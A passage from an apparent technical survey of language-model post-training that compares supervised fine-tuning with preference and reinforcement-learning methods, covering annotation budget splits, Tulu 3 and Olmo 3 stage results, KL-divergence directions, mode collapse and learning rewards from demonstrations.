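The odds of a response are p/(1−p), where p is its probability under the model, averaged over tokens so that long responses are not at a disadvantage. The first term trains the model to write responses like the chosen one, and the second lowers the odds of the rejected response relative to the chosen one. ORPO needs no reference policy, so it has no penalty for moving away from the base model's style. The whole budget goes on pairs, so there is no split to decide. But every chosen response also serves as a demonstration, so it has to be good enough to imitate,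 not merely better than the rejected one.

### What demonstrations and comparisons cost

Demonstrations and preference judgements rarely cost the same. In early 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference judgement to generate maths data with GPT-4o. At those prices, $10 buys about 4,300 demonstrations or 9,100 preference judgements.

For human work, they took prices from two earlier studies, $0.50 to $1.00 for a written example and $0.67 for a comparison. They describe the cost ratio of examples to comparisons as between 2:1 and 1:1, but these prices give a range from about 1.5:1 down to 0.75:1, so a human comparison may cost more than a written example. On these figures, the common assumption that comparisons are cheaper is better supported for synthetic data than for human data.

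Raghavendra and colleagues then simulated other cost ratios for maths and instruction following on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, with demonstrations costing from a fifth to ten times as much as comparisons. Spending most of the budget on SFT was better only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. Under most other cost ratios, it was better to buy some demonstrations first and spend the rest on comparisons.

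Demonstrations are still needed even when they are expensive. If a model needs about 1,000 of them to overcome the cold start, they are effectively a fixed cost. At a price ratio of 10:1, they cost as much as 10,000 comparisons, so SFT could take half the money while supplying only a small fraction of the examples.

### How exact does the split need to be?

Finding the best split by trial and error requires training the model many times. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked how much a developer loses by choosing a split that is not quite the best. They used the same four tasks and largely the same data as Raghavendra and colleagues, with models of up to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families.

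Besides DPO, they tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a prompt, scores them and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They tested GRPO only on Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, while the 14-billion-parameter model received only DPO.

Let P(r) be a model's score when a share r of the budget goes to SFT. For a tolerance ε, Wang and colleagues count a split as acceptable if

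P(r) ≥ (1 − ε) · max P

They measured the distance between the lowest and highest acceptable shares, using the same five shares as Raghavendra and colleagues. With a tolerance of 10%, this range covered 55–75% of all possible splits for most tasks in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which means roughly three or four of the five shares were acceptable. The gaps between splits narrowed as budgets grew beyond 5,000 examples.

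A tolerance of 10% is generous, though. If the best split gives an accuracy of 80%, any split that reaches 72% counts as acceptable, and many developers would care about those eight points. The tolerance is harder to interpret for helpfulness, which Wang and colleagues scored with a reward model, because such rewards have no natural zero point. The reward for Qwen2.5 7B was about 2.0 before any training and about 2.3 afterwards. A split that reached 2.07 would count as acceptable, despite losing about three quarters of the improvement.

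They define tolerance as a percentage of each model's best score, which also affects their finding that the acceptable range generally widens as models grow. Suppose that a poor split lowers accuracy by six points in both a small and a large model. If the small model's best score is 30%, a 10% tolerance allows a loss of three points, so the split is unacceptable. If the large model's best score is 80%, the same tolerance allows a loss of eight points, so the split is acceptable. The range is wider for the large model even though both models are equally sensitive to the split.

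Wang and colleagues checked for this by allowing every model in a family to lose the same number of points, a margin they set from the smallest model's best score. In the Qwen models, most of the widening remained. In the Llama models it was weaker, and for maths it reversed, leaving only one acceptable split at 8 billion parameters. They attribute the Llama maths result to the 1-billion-parameter model, whose low score made the margin too strict for the larger model. They also accept that the widening results from using a fixed relative tolerance and is not evidence that larger models are less sensitive to the split.

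Their practical advice, which relies less on the widening, is to try the five shares on the smallest model in a family, keep those that score within 5–10% of its best, and use the middle of that range for the large model. Across the models from 1 to 8 billion parameters, this gave an acceptable split in 94.3% of cases with a 5% tolerance and 97.1% with a 10% one.

Dividing the budget in half was less reliable than carrying over splits from the smallest model. For helpfulness in the Llama family, an even split came within 5% of the best score in 20% of cases, compared with 95% for the carried-over splits. It came within 10% in 70% of cases. A wide range of acceptable splits is therefore of limited use to a developer who doesn't know where it lies. On the researchers' hardware, the search on a 1-billion-parameter model cost about $2, the same as one run of the 8-billion-parameter model.

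The range also depended on what the budget had to pay for. It generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive relative to pairs. But when Wang and colleagues measured the budget in computing time, the result was quite different. DPO takes two to three times as long per example as SFT, and for maths the smallest Llama had only one acceptable split even with a 10% tolerance. (Human annotation costs over a thousand times more than training on the same example, so computing time matters mainly when the data are synthetic.)

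Both studies favour using some of each kind of data. Wang and colleagues found that runs without SFT were consistently worse than the others, so they left those runs out of their cost analysis. The two studies are not fully independent, because they share most of their data.

The second study mainly shows that there is no single best ratio. Raghavendra and colleagues recommend about three preference pairs for every demonstration, but Wang and colleagues found that quite different splits often give similar scores from 5,000 examples upwards. This fits the explanation that performance had levelled off in the comparison between 5,000 and 20,000 examples. Below 5,000, the ranking of the splits fluctuated so much that Wang and colleagues excluded those budgets from their main analysis. It is plausible that pure SFT works better at very small budgets, but less certain that the crossover is at exactly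 1,000 examples.

Neither study tested how well its splits work for a general assistant. Both trained and tested each model on a single task. A general assistant needs many skills, and its developers often have far larger budgets.

### What each stage adds in published recipes

Few developers of leading models describe their post-training in enough detail to separate the stages. The clearest evidence comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data, code and intermediate models. Its report *Tulu 3* (2024) describes training Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model receives a reward only if a program confirms that its answer is correct, for example by checking the result of a maths problem.

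With 70 billion parameters, the model averaged 72.6 across 12 benchmarks after SFT, 76.2 after DPO and 76.2 after RLVR. With 405 billion parameters and slightly different benchmarks, it averaged 77.5, 79.6 and 80.7. The 70-billion-parameter SFT score needs some caution, because repeating SFT with three random seeds gave averages from 70.0 to 72.6. DPO's 3.6-point gain at that size is larger than this 2.6-point spread. RLVR's gains of 0 and 1.1 points are smaller, although nobody measured the spread for the later stages.

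Much of DPO's contribution came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges chat responses. The 70-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score rose from 26.3 to 49.6, which accounts for more than half of the gain in its average across all benchmarks. For the 405-billion-parameter model, AlpacaEval accounts for almost nine tenths of the gain, and DPO raised the average of the other benchmarks by only about a quarter of a point.

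DPO also weakened some abilities. The smaller model's safety score dropped from 94.4 to 89.0, and the larger model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, dropped from 63.4 to 59.9. RLVR then raised that MATH score to 67.3.

In *Tulu 3*, adding unique prompts to the preference data improved the results of DPO, but building more pairs from the same prompts did not. A set of 383,000 pairs performed about as well as one of 64,000 when both covered the same 64,000 prompts. Prompts that the model had not seen during SFT worked slightly better than reused ones, although the best dataset contained both.

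The institute used the same recipe for its OLMo 2 models, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports consistent improvements from the RLVR stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) extends the recipe to models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The table gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter version after each stage. The last column shows Olmo 3.1, for which the developers continued reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps.

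| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RL (Olmo 3) | After longer RL (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

In this model, unlike in the largest Tülu 3, DPO clearly improved other skills as well as chat. It produced most of the gain in programming and a good part of the gain in maths. DPO made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions, and the overall improvement there came from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also gradually reversed DPO's gain on AlpacaEval, and by the end of the longer run the chat score had returned to its level after SFT. A developer who cared mostly about chat might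 therefore prefer to stop earlier.

The developers also tested whether more SFT could replace the preference stage. When they trained the SFT model further on responses from Qwen3 32B, another reasoning model, its performance fell. When they instead used DPO and paired the same kind of responses with even worse ones, its performance improved. The section on rejected responses examines why. They report that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT.

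The developers of Olmo 3 split their data very differently from how Raghavendra and colleagues recommend. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which studies the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, the reasoning version learned from about 2.3 million demonstrations, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, or more than ten demonstrations for every pair. Two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated the demonstrations, so nobody had to write them by hand. They covered maths, programming, chat and safety, among other areas. The budget was more than a hundred times larger than any in the two allocation studies, so the difference does not contradict their findings, but it does show how little can be inferred from them about training at this scale.

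### When developers skip preference training

Most open reasoning models have no preference stage. *Olmo 3* attributes this to the view that preference training is for matching human tastes and values rather than improving reasoning. OpenThoughts3 and s1, for example, used SFT alone. SmolLM3 is an exception that used SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning.

Where a program can check the answer, developers have a further reason to skip preference pairs, because the program replaces the judge and can score any number of new responses at very little cost. Some developers have skipped SFT as well. Raghavendra and colleagues cite DeepSeek's work on R1, in which reinforcement learning improved a base model's reasoning without demonstrations. The Olmo 3 family also includes a version trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

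The cold-start problem can recur in this setting, but for a different reason. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses. If all the responses are wrong, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If a base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of four responses, the size that Wang and colleagues used, contains at least one correct answer only about 4% of the time. If SFT raises the success rate to 20%, this rises to about 59%.

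A base model can do without demonstrations only if it already succeeds often enough to learn from reinforcement learning. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training with one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) advises developers to get SFT working first and then, if the reward still stays at zero, to give partial credit for answers that are not fully correct.

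## Does the choice of divergence explain the difference?

One popular explanation for why SFT and RLHF produce different models is that they minimise the KL divergence in different directions. SFT minimises the forward KL, which averages over the experts' responses and so heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to something that experts often do. The model therefore spreads its probability widely, including over responses that experts would rarely give, which researchers call mass-covering behaviour. RLHF minimises the reverse KL, which averages over the model's own responses. This penalises the model for responses that are improbable under the target, but only slightly for neglecting many good ones, so it can concentrate its probability on the rest. Researchers call this mode-seeking behaviour (a mode is a peak in a distribution).

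The explanation is attractive because it would account for two observations at once. Judges would prefer RLHF models because these models rarely give poor responses, and RLHF models would write less varied text because they had dropped some of the good ones. (A later section examines how much variety they actually lose.)

### Two imperfect models

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A to D, which experts give with probabilities (0.48, 0.02, 0.02, 0.48). A and D are good responses, while B and C are mistakes. Suppose also that the model is so limited that it can only give all four responses equally often or concentrate on A, with probabilities (0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02).

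| Model | Forward KL from the experts | Reverse KL from the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Concentrated on A | 1.20 | 0.57 |

Training with the forward KL would select the uniform model, and training with the reverse KL would select the concentrated one. The concentrated model has a high forward KL because it gives D a probability of only 0.02, which contributes 0.48 × log(0.48/0.02) ≈ 1.53. The negative term for A brings the total down to 1.20. The uniform model has a high reverse KL because it puts half its probability on the mistakes, B and C, which together contribute 2 × 0.25 × log(0.25/0.02) ≈ 1.26.

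The uniform model makes a mistake half the time and the concentrated model 4% of the time. A judge who sees one response per prompt would therefore prefer the concentrated model. But someone who asks for several different ideas would find that this model almost never offers D.

### Demonstrations with other divergences

If the direction of the KL were the whole story, developers could obtain the concentration of RLHF from demonstrations alone, by minimising a different divergence. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, works out what this would involve. (Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour.)

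For whole responses, minimising the forward KL gives the ordinary SFT loss. Sun also considers the distribution of single steps, where a step is the text so far plus the next token. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this distribution the state–action occupancy measure. In his derivation, the probability of a step includes the probability of every token that led up to it, so an early token enters the loss many times and the last token only once. The result is an SFT loss that gives the token at position k of a response with final position K a weight of

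(K − k) / K

A token a quarter of the way through the sequence has a weight of 0.75, and one three quarters of the way through has a weight of 0.25. Sun suggests that this emphasis on early tokens may help limit compounding errors, the weakness SFT inherits from behaviour cloning.

To minimise the reverse KL, developers need to know how likely an expert would have been to write the model's own responses, which demonstrations don't show. The usual solution is to train a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability D(x,y) that a response came from an expert and not from the model. For the best possible discriminator,

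log( D(x,y) / (1 − D(x,y)) ) = log( π_E(y|x) / π(y|x) )

The average of the right-hand side over the model's samples is the negative of the reverse KL, so the model can maximise the left-hand side as its reward. (Sun's formula minimises this quantity instead, apparently because of a sign error.) If the discriminator gives a 90% probability that a response came from an expert, then experts are nine times as likely as the model to write it, and the reward is log 9 ≈ 2.2.

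The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of two distributions lies from their average, also needs a discriminator. The discriminator is trained to tell the two sources apart, while the model is trained to produce samples that the discriminator misclassifies. This is called adversarial imitation, and the next section discusses whether it works for language models.

Sun recommends SFT for closed-ended tasks and adversarial methods for open-ended ones, especially when demonstrations are scarce. There is some logic to this, since the experts' distribution has a single peak when a question has one right answer, whereas a limited model trained to cover many good answers will also produce poor ones. But users are most likely to value variety in open-ended tasks, and mode-seeking training may reduce it. Sun's advice is best read as a hypothesis. He promises empirical evidence in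 his introduction, but the note, which he labels as preliminary, reports no experiments, and for the claim about scarce demonstrations he relies on an earlier study of imitation learning from a robotics conference.

### RLHF as a projection

As the first section showed, RLHF amounts to minimising the reverse KL to π*, the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). If J(π) is the value of the RLHF objective on a single prompt, then

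J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

This holds for every policy, not just π*. If the network cannot represent π*, RLHF can at best find the representable policy with the lowest reverse KL to it, which is a projection of π* onto the set of policies the network can represent. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for policies that generate one token at a time in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

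In the four-response example, suppose that π* happened to equal the experts' distribution. With β = 1, J would be 0.94 − 0.57 = 0.37 higher for the concentrated model than for the uniform one, so RLHF would select the concentrated model. This part of the explanation is a mathematical fact about idealised RLHF, but it is less clear whether it explains the behaviour of real models.

### The same target under four divergences

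A fair test of the explanation would keep the target fixed and change only the divergence. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, ran such a test. An f-divergence compares a model π with a target p through their ratio:

D_f(π‖p) = E_y∼p [ f( π(y) / p(y) ) ]

Here f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. Different choices of f give the forward KL, the reverse KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

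Go and colleagues show that a model can minimise any of these divergences by learning from its own samples. Each sample receives a pseudo-reward that depends on p/π, and training makes samples with above-average pseudo-rewards more likely. This is ordinary RLHF when the divergence is the reverse KL and the target is π*. The table gives the pseudo-reward, up to a constant that does not affect training, for a response that is 100 times more likely under the target than under the model, and for one that is 100 times less likely.

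| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | Target 100 times more likely | Target 100 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π | 100 | 0.01 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| Total variation | 0.5 if p > π, −0.5 if p < π | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + p/π) − log 2 | 3.9 | −0.7 |

The forward KL gives an enormous pseudo-reward to a response that the model neglects, but nearly the same pseudo-reward to all responses that it overproduces. Under the reverse KL, the penalty for overproducing a response keeps growing as its target probability falls.

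Most of the experiments used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. In one, the reward came from a positive-sentiment classifier, and β was 0.1. The reverse-KL variant produced the most positive text, but its output became less varied and stayed far from the target by every measure except the reverse KL. The other three variants reduced all four divergences. Over several tasks, the reverse KL tended to give high alignment scores and little diversity, the forward KL gave the opposite, and Jensen–Shannon balanced the two. The ordering held in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Because the target was the same throughout, these results are good evidence that the divergence can matter.

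The researchers also show that the choice of divergence does not always have the effect the textbook account predicts. When the task was to include a particular word, such as "amazing" or "Wikileaks", the forward-KL variant ended further from the target than the other variants, even when distance was measured by the forward KL. They suspect that its very large pseudo-rewards made training noisy. SFT avoids this problem because people have already supplied samples from its target.

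In another experiment, Go and colleagues used a target with the same architecture as the model, so that an exact match was possible. The reverse-KL variant lost variety early in training, but later regained it and covered the rest of the distribution. The early loss cannot be due to the model being unable to match the target, but the recovery suggests that this inability caused much of the lasting loss in the other experiments.

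### What happens when the model is flexible enough?

Both directions of the KL are zero when the model equals the target and positive otherwise. If the model in the four-response example could represent any four probabilities, minimising either direction would give (0.48, 0.02, 0.02, 0.48). The two directions can have different minimisers only when the model cannot match the target exactly.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a target that has two peaks. A single bell curve fitted with the reverse KL settles on one peak, while one fitted with the forward KL stretches across both. A distribution that can take any shape recovers both peaks with either KL. The researchers argue that large language models are more like the flexible distribution than the bell curve. That seems right about what such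 models can represent, although real training stops before it reaches the exact optimum.

A second difficulty is that SFT and RLHF usually have different targets: the experts' distribution for SFT and π* for RLHF. Suppose that experts choose A and D equally often, but the reward model scores A slightly higher. Even if both models matched their targets perfectly, so that the direction of the KL made no difference, the SFT model would give A and D equally often, while the RLHF model might give almost nothing but A.

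The SFT loss can also produce a concentrated model if its data are concentrated. Some methods sample many responses from a model, keep those with the highest rewards and fine-tune on them. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret this as minimising a forward KL to an approximation of π*. These methods use the ordinary SFT loss, but their target is much closer to that of RLHF.

### DPO also minimises a forward KL

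Fitting a model by maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL from the data to the model. Swamy and colleagues point out that this applies to preference labels as well as demonstrations. RLHF first minimises a forward KL when it fits the reward model to the labels, then a reverse KL when it trains the policy. DPO fits the policy to the labels directly, so it minimises only a forward KL.

Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes lead to the same policy under idealised conditions. The policy and the reward model must be able to express the same rewards, and training must find the exact optimum. When there is a reference policy, the ideal solution must also lie within the set of policies that the network can represent. (A later section explains why RLHF and DPO still differ in practice.)

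The summarisation experiment by Rafailov and colleagues is a serious problem for the view that SFT does worse because it minimises a forward KL. DPO clearly improved on the SFT model, while fine-tuning on only the preferred summaries from the same pairs did not. Both methods maximise a likelihood, so the direction of the KL cannot explain why only DPO helped.

Winners-only fine-tuning and DPO both maximise likelihood, but the first fits a distribution over whole responses, while DPO fits one over the two possible outcomes of a comparison. If judges prefer a polite reply to a curt one 88% of the time, any policy with an implicit reward gap of 2 between the two replies fits those judgements perfectly, whether the replies are common or rare. A model can therefore cover both outcomes of a comparison without covering all good responses.

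Divergences enter preference training in another way in the work of Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*. They look at the divergence between the aligned and unaligned responses in the training data, where the explanation above concerns the divergence between the model and a target. One can estimate such a divergence by searching for a function T that separates samples of the two kinds. For the KL divergence,

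KL(P‖Q) = max_T { E_P[ T ] − log E_Q[ exp(T) ] }

Haldar and colleagues show that several preference losses carry out a search of this sort, with the implicit reward in place of T. KTO, the method that learns from responses marked as good or bad, estimates total variation. A related method called BCO (binary classifier optimisation) estimates the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For DPO they could prove only a bound in terms of total variation. They also propose a new loss, KLDO, which estimates the KL divergence. The best policy under BCO or KLDO is

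π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x) )^(1/β)

where p₊ and p₋ are the distributions of aligned and unaligned responses. With β = 1, a response that is nine times as common among the aligned examples as among the unaligned ones gets nine times its original weight. This has the same form as the RLHF optimum, with the log-ratio of the two distributions as the reward.

Haldar and colleagues expected DPO to do worse than the other methods because the quantity it estimates stops growing once the two distributions are far apart. They tested them all on five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. BCO had the lowest rate of successful attacks on three models and KLDO on two. DPO's rate ranged from 4.6% to 87.7%.

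However, these results came from training data that contrasted helpful answers with refusals. After training on this data, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave in to 4.7% of attacks with BCO, 6.2% with DPO and 10.8% with KLDO. When Haldar and colleagues trained the same model on ordinary preference data, the rates rose to 9.8%, 8.8% and 22.1%, which put DPO slightly ahead of BCO. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, KLDO did worse than DPO on this model with both kinds of data. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026), which extends the framework to reinforcement learning, explicitly does not try to identify a best divergence. The framework also has no direct counterpart in SFT, which uses no unaligned examples.

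### Reward scale and β

GX-Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation for the loss of variety. They argue that the usual RLHF target often contains very little variety to begin with, so a policy that solves the problem perfectly will lose it too. Their argument starts from the ratio of two responses under π*, in which Z(x) cancels:

log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

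If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, the ratio of their new probabilities grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the higher-reward response becomes e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely as the other.

They also work out what happens if developers replace the usual reverse-KL penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), with a forward-KL penalty, KL(π_ref‖π). The optimum is then

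π(y) = β π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where the constant Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Here, too, a small β moves most of the probability to the response with the highest reward.

In the four-response example, let the reference policy be (0.48, 0.02, 0.02, 0.48), and let the rewards be 1 for A, 0.9 for D and 0 for the mistakes. The table compares the two penalties by the probability of D in the best possible policy.

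| β | D with a reverse-KL penalty | D with a forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.6% |
| 0.001 | Practically zero | 0.5% |

Changing β has a much larger effect than changing the direction of the penalty. With either penalty, D is almost as common as A when β is 1 and rare when β is 0.001. The direction makes little difference until β is small, when the forward-KL penalty preserves somewhat more of D.

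Tasks with right and wrong answers present a different problem when every correct answer has a reward of 1. The last term of the formula for the ratio then disappears, so correct answers keep their proportions from the reference policy. A correct solution that was 15 times rarer than another before training remains 15 times rarer in the ideal policy, whatever the value of β. The same is true with a forward-KL penalty.

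GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to answer "1" or "2", with equal reward for both. In all but one of the standard runs, the model ended up giving only one of the answers, usually "1", which the base model already favoured. Their formula explains why training did not make the two answers equally common. But it predicts that training should preserve the original proportions, so it does not explain why one answer almost disappeared, or why that was sometimes the answer the base model had favoured.

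Part of the answer probably lies in how the policy changes during training. Take a simple policy with one adjustable score per response, and two correct responses, y₁ and y₂, each with a reward of 1. If training follows the gradient of the average reward without a penalty, then

rate of change of log( π(y₁) / π(y₂) ) = ( π(y₁) − π(y₂) ) · ( 1 − average reward )

As long as the policy still makes mistakes, training samples and reinforces the more common answer more often, so that answer becomes even more common relative to the other. With a limited number of samples, the less common answer can also overtake it by chance. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* likewise argues that weak regularisation does not fully explain the collapse, which it attributes to the objective of maximising average reward.

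GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the target. For every response y whose reward exceeds a threshold, they replace the reward with

r(z) + β ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

where z is the high-reward response that is most likely under the reference policy. Substituting this into the formula for π* gives every good response the same probability. With this change, many runs on the "1 or 2" task produced both answers about equally often, and the remedy worked with either direction of the KL penalty. On creative questions it raised scores from a separate reward model, but a measure of variety in meaning did not improve over standard training.

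The direction of the KL still matters. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β causes collapse precisely when the model cannot represent its target. Suppose a varied policy gives valid answers 95% of the time and a narrow one always does, but the narrow policy's KL divergence from the base model is larger by 5. The narrow policy scores higher on the RLHF objective if its 0.05 gain in reward exceeds its extra KL penalty of 5β, which happens when β is below 0.01. A policy that kept all the base model's valid answers and removed only the invalid ones would score higher than both, but the network may be unable to represent it.

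The 2026 conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is therefore more cautious than the original. It states that the choice of penalty affects both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises.

### Experiments with forward-KL penalties

Several researchers have tried to preserve variety by changing the penalty from a reverse KL to a forward KL. This differs from minimising a forward KL to π*, which would mean fine-tuning on samples from π*. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that reward maximisation with a forward-KL penalty does not, in general, follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. The penalty is easier to understand as SFT on the reference policy's outputs, which the model has to keep reproducing while it learns from rewards.

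*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained with a forward-KL penalty solved problems in several styles, while those trained with a reverse-KL penalty used only one. With a reverse-KL penalty or none at all, pass@k (the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct) fell during training. The formula does not predict this difference, because correct answers with equal rewards have the same ideal proportions under both penalties. The difference must therefore come from the path that training takes or from the limits of the network.

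Other results are less favourable. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward-KL one for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths, probably because the forward KL kept the output too random. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that neither KL direction reliably prevents a model from settling on a single strategy, although its demonstrations of fitting a distribution with several peaks used a network of only 24 parameters. There is no consensus yet, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) still blames the reverse KL for the loss of variety in reasoning models.

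Studies agree more closely that the strength of the penalty matters. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety keeps declining without a KL penalty. A penalty preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy, and it is useful only if the base model is already reasonably capable.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows how much the penalty's effect depends on the task. The paper tested six penalty strengths (β from 0.001 to 0.3) on Qwen2.5-0.5B and compared the penalty with replay, which retrains the model on correct solutions it found earlier. On a task called PantryPlan, the strongest penalty gave a diversity score of 0.931 and a pass@8 of 82.5%, against 0.557 and 79.7% for replay. The initial policy already had a diversity score of 0.91, so the penalty had much variety to preserve. On a maths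 task, the same penalty again gave more variety than replay, but its pass@8 was only 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for replay. The initial model could rarely solve the maths problems, and the penalty kept it from learning to solve them by holding it close to that starting point.

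## Can demonstrations be used better than by plain imitation?

SFT may fall short of preference training because its demonstrations are too few or too mediocre, or because imitating them token by token makes poor use of them. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by keeping the demonstrations fixed and changing only how the model learns from them. If another method gets much better results from the same demonstrations, the SFT loss explains at least part of the shortfall.

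There are also practical reasons for wanting such a method. Besides the noise in preference labels, Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, point out that an organisation may already own good demonstrations, such as medical records or customer-service conversations, that it cannot share with outside annotators. (Their further claim that demonstrations always have higher quality is too strong, as the Reddit summaries showed.)

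### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from an expert's behaviour to a reward that would explain it, then trains a policy to obtain that reward. In the version that Zeng and colleagues describe, the reward should make the demonstrations as probable as possible under the best policy for that reward:

max_r E_(x,y)∼D [ log π*_r(y|x) ]

Here π*_r is the RLHF optimum, in which exp(r/β) reweights the reference policy. Inserting its formula gives

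log π*_r(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

A higher reward for the demonstrated response increases the second term. A higher reward for every response would achieve nothing, because Z(x) would rise by the same factor. The gradient with respect to the reward model's parameters is proportional to

E_y∼D [ ∇r(x,y) ] − E_y∼π*_r [ ∇r(x,y) ]

Training therefore raises the reward of the expert's responses and lowers the reward of responses the policy tends to give. Developers alternate between training the reward model to prefer the demonstrations to samples from the current policy and improving the policy against the new reward. The procedure resembles RLHF but needs no judge, because the expert's response always counts as the winner. Adversarial imitation works the same way, with a discriminator in place of the reward model.

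Zeng and colleagues present IRL as SFT with an added constraint, namely that the policy has to be optimal for some reward. On its own, this constraint excludes almost nothing. Any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), provided it gives no probability to responses that the reference policy rules out. If r can be any function, IRL and SFT therefore have the same best policy, the one that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. Any advantage of IRL has to come from a reward model that favours simple rewards, or from how the two methods behave before they reach their optimum. (The section on reward models and fresh samples examines the case for simple rewards.)

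### Do mistakes compound in text?

The classical argument for IRL starts from the way errors compound in behaviour cloning. Suppose that an imitator has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step. If it recovers at once, it makes one bad step in 1,000 on average. If it never recovers, it averages about 5 bad steps in a sequence of 100 and about 370 in a sequence of 1,000. Zeng and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the loss from behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the sequence length.

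IRL is supposed to prevent this because a reward can also score situations that no expert visited. A driving policy that drifts towards the edge of the road receives a low reward and learns to steer back. Learning this takes practice, which requires access to the environment or a model of how it responds.

This requirement is trivial for text because, as Sun and van der Schaar explain, the next situation is the text so far with the chosen token appended. Developers can therefore generate as many practice responses as they like without asking the experts for anything more.

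However, Swamy and colleagues doubt that practice has its usual benefit here. The standard argument is that practice teaches a learner to recover from mistakes, as when a driver steers back into the lane, and recovery seems to require some way to backtrack. A language model usually cannot delete a token, so once it has written a false statement, no later token can bring back the text that the expert would have written. Practice can still teach the model to avoid the mistake. The objection is perhaps less serious for models that reason at length, since they can write that an earlier step was wrong and continue from there.

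The quadratic growth is also a worst case. The SFT loss adds up over all the tokens, so it limits the error in the response as a whole. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average rewards of the expert and the model differ by at most

√( KL(π_E‖π) / 2 )

A total divergence of 0.02 limits the difference to 0.1, whether the response has ten tokens or ten thousand. This helps to explain why the recent theory that Zeng and colleagues cite finds no deterioration over long sequences when training reaches the exact minimum of the loss. But the bound is useful only if the total divergence is small, and the total grows with length if every token contributes the same small amount.

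### Does SFT already learn a reward?

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that SFT is itself a special case of learning a reward from demonstrations. For whole responses, the objective they start from is

min_π D_f(π‖π_E) + β KL(π‖π_ref)

The first term draws the model towards the experts and the second keeps it near the base model. An f-divergence can also take the form of a search over functions, and here the function acts as a reward with its sign reversed. After this change, the problem becomes

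min_r { E_y∼π_E [ f*(−r) ] + max_π ( E_y∼π [ r ] − β KL(π‖π_ref) ) }

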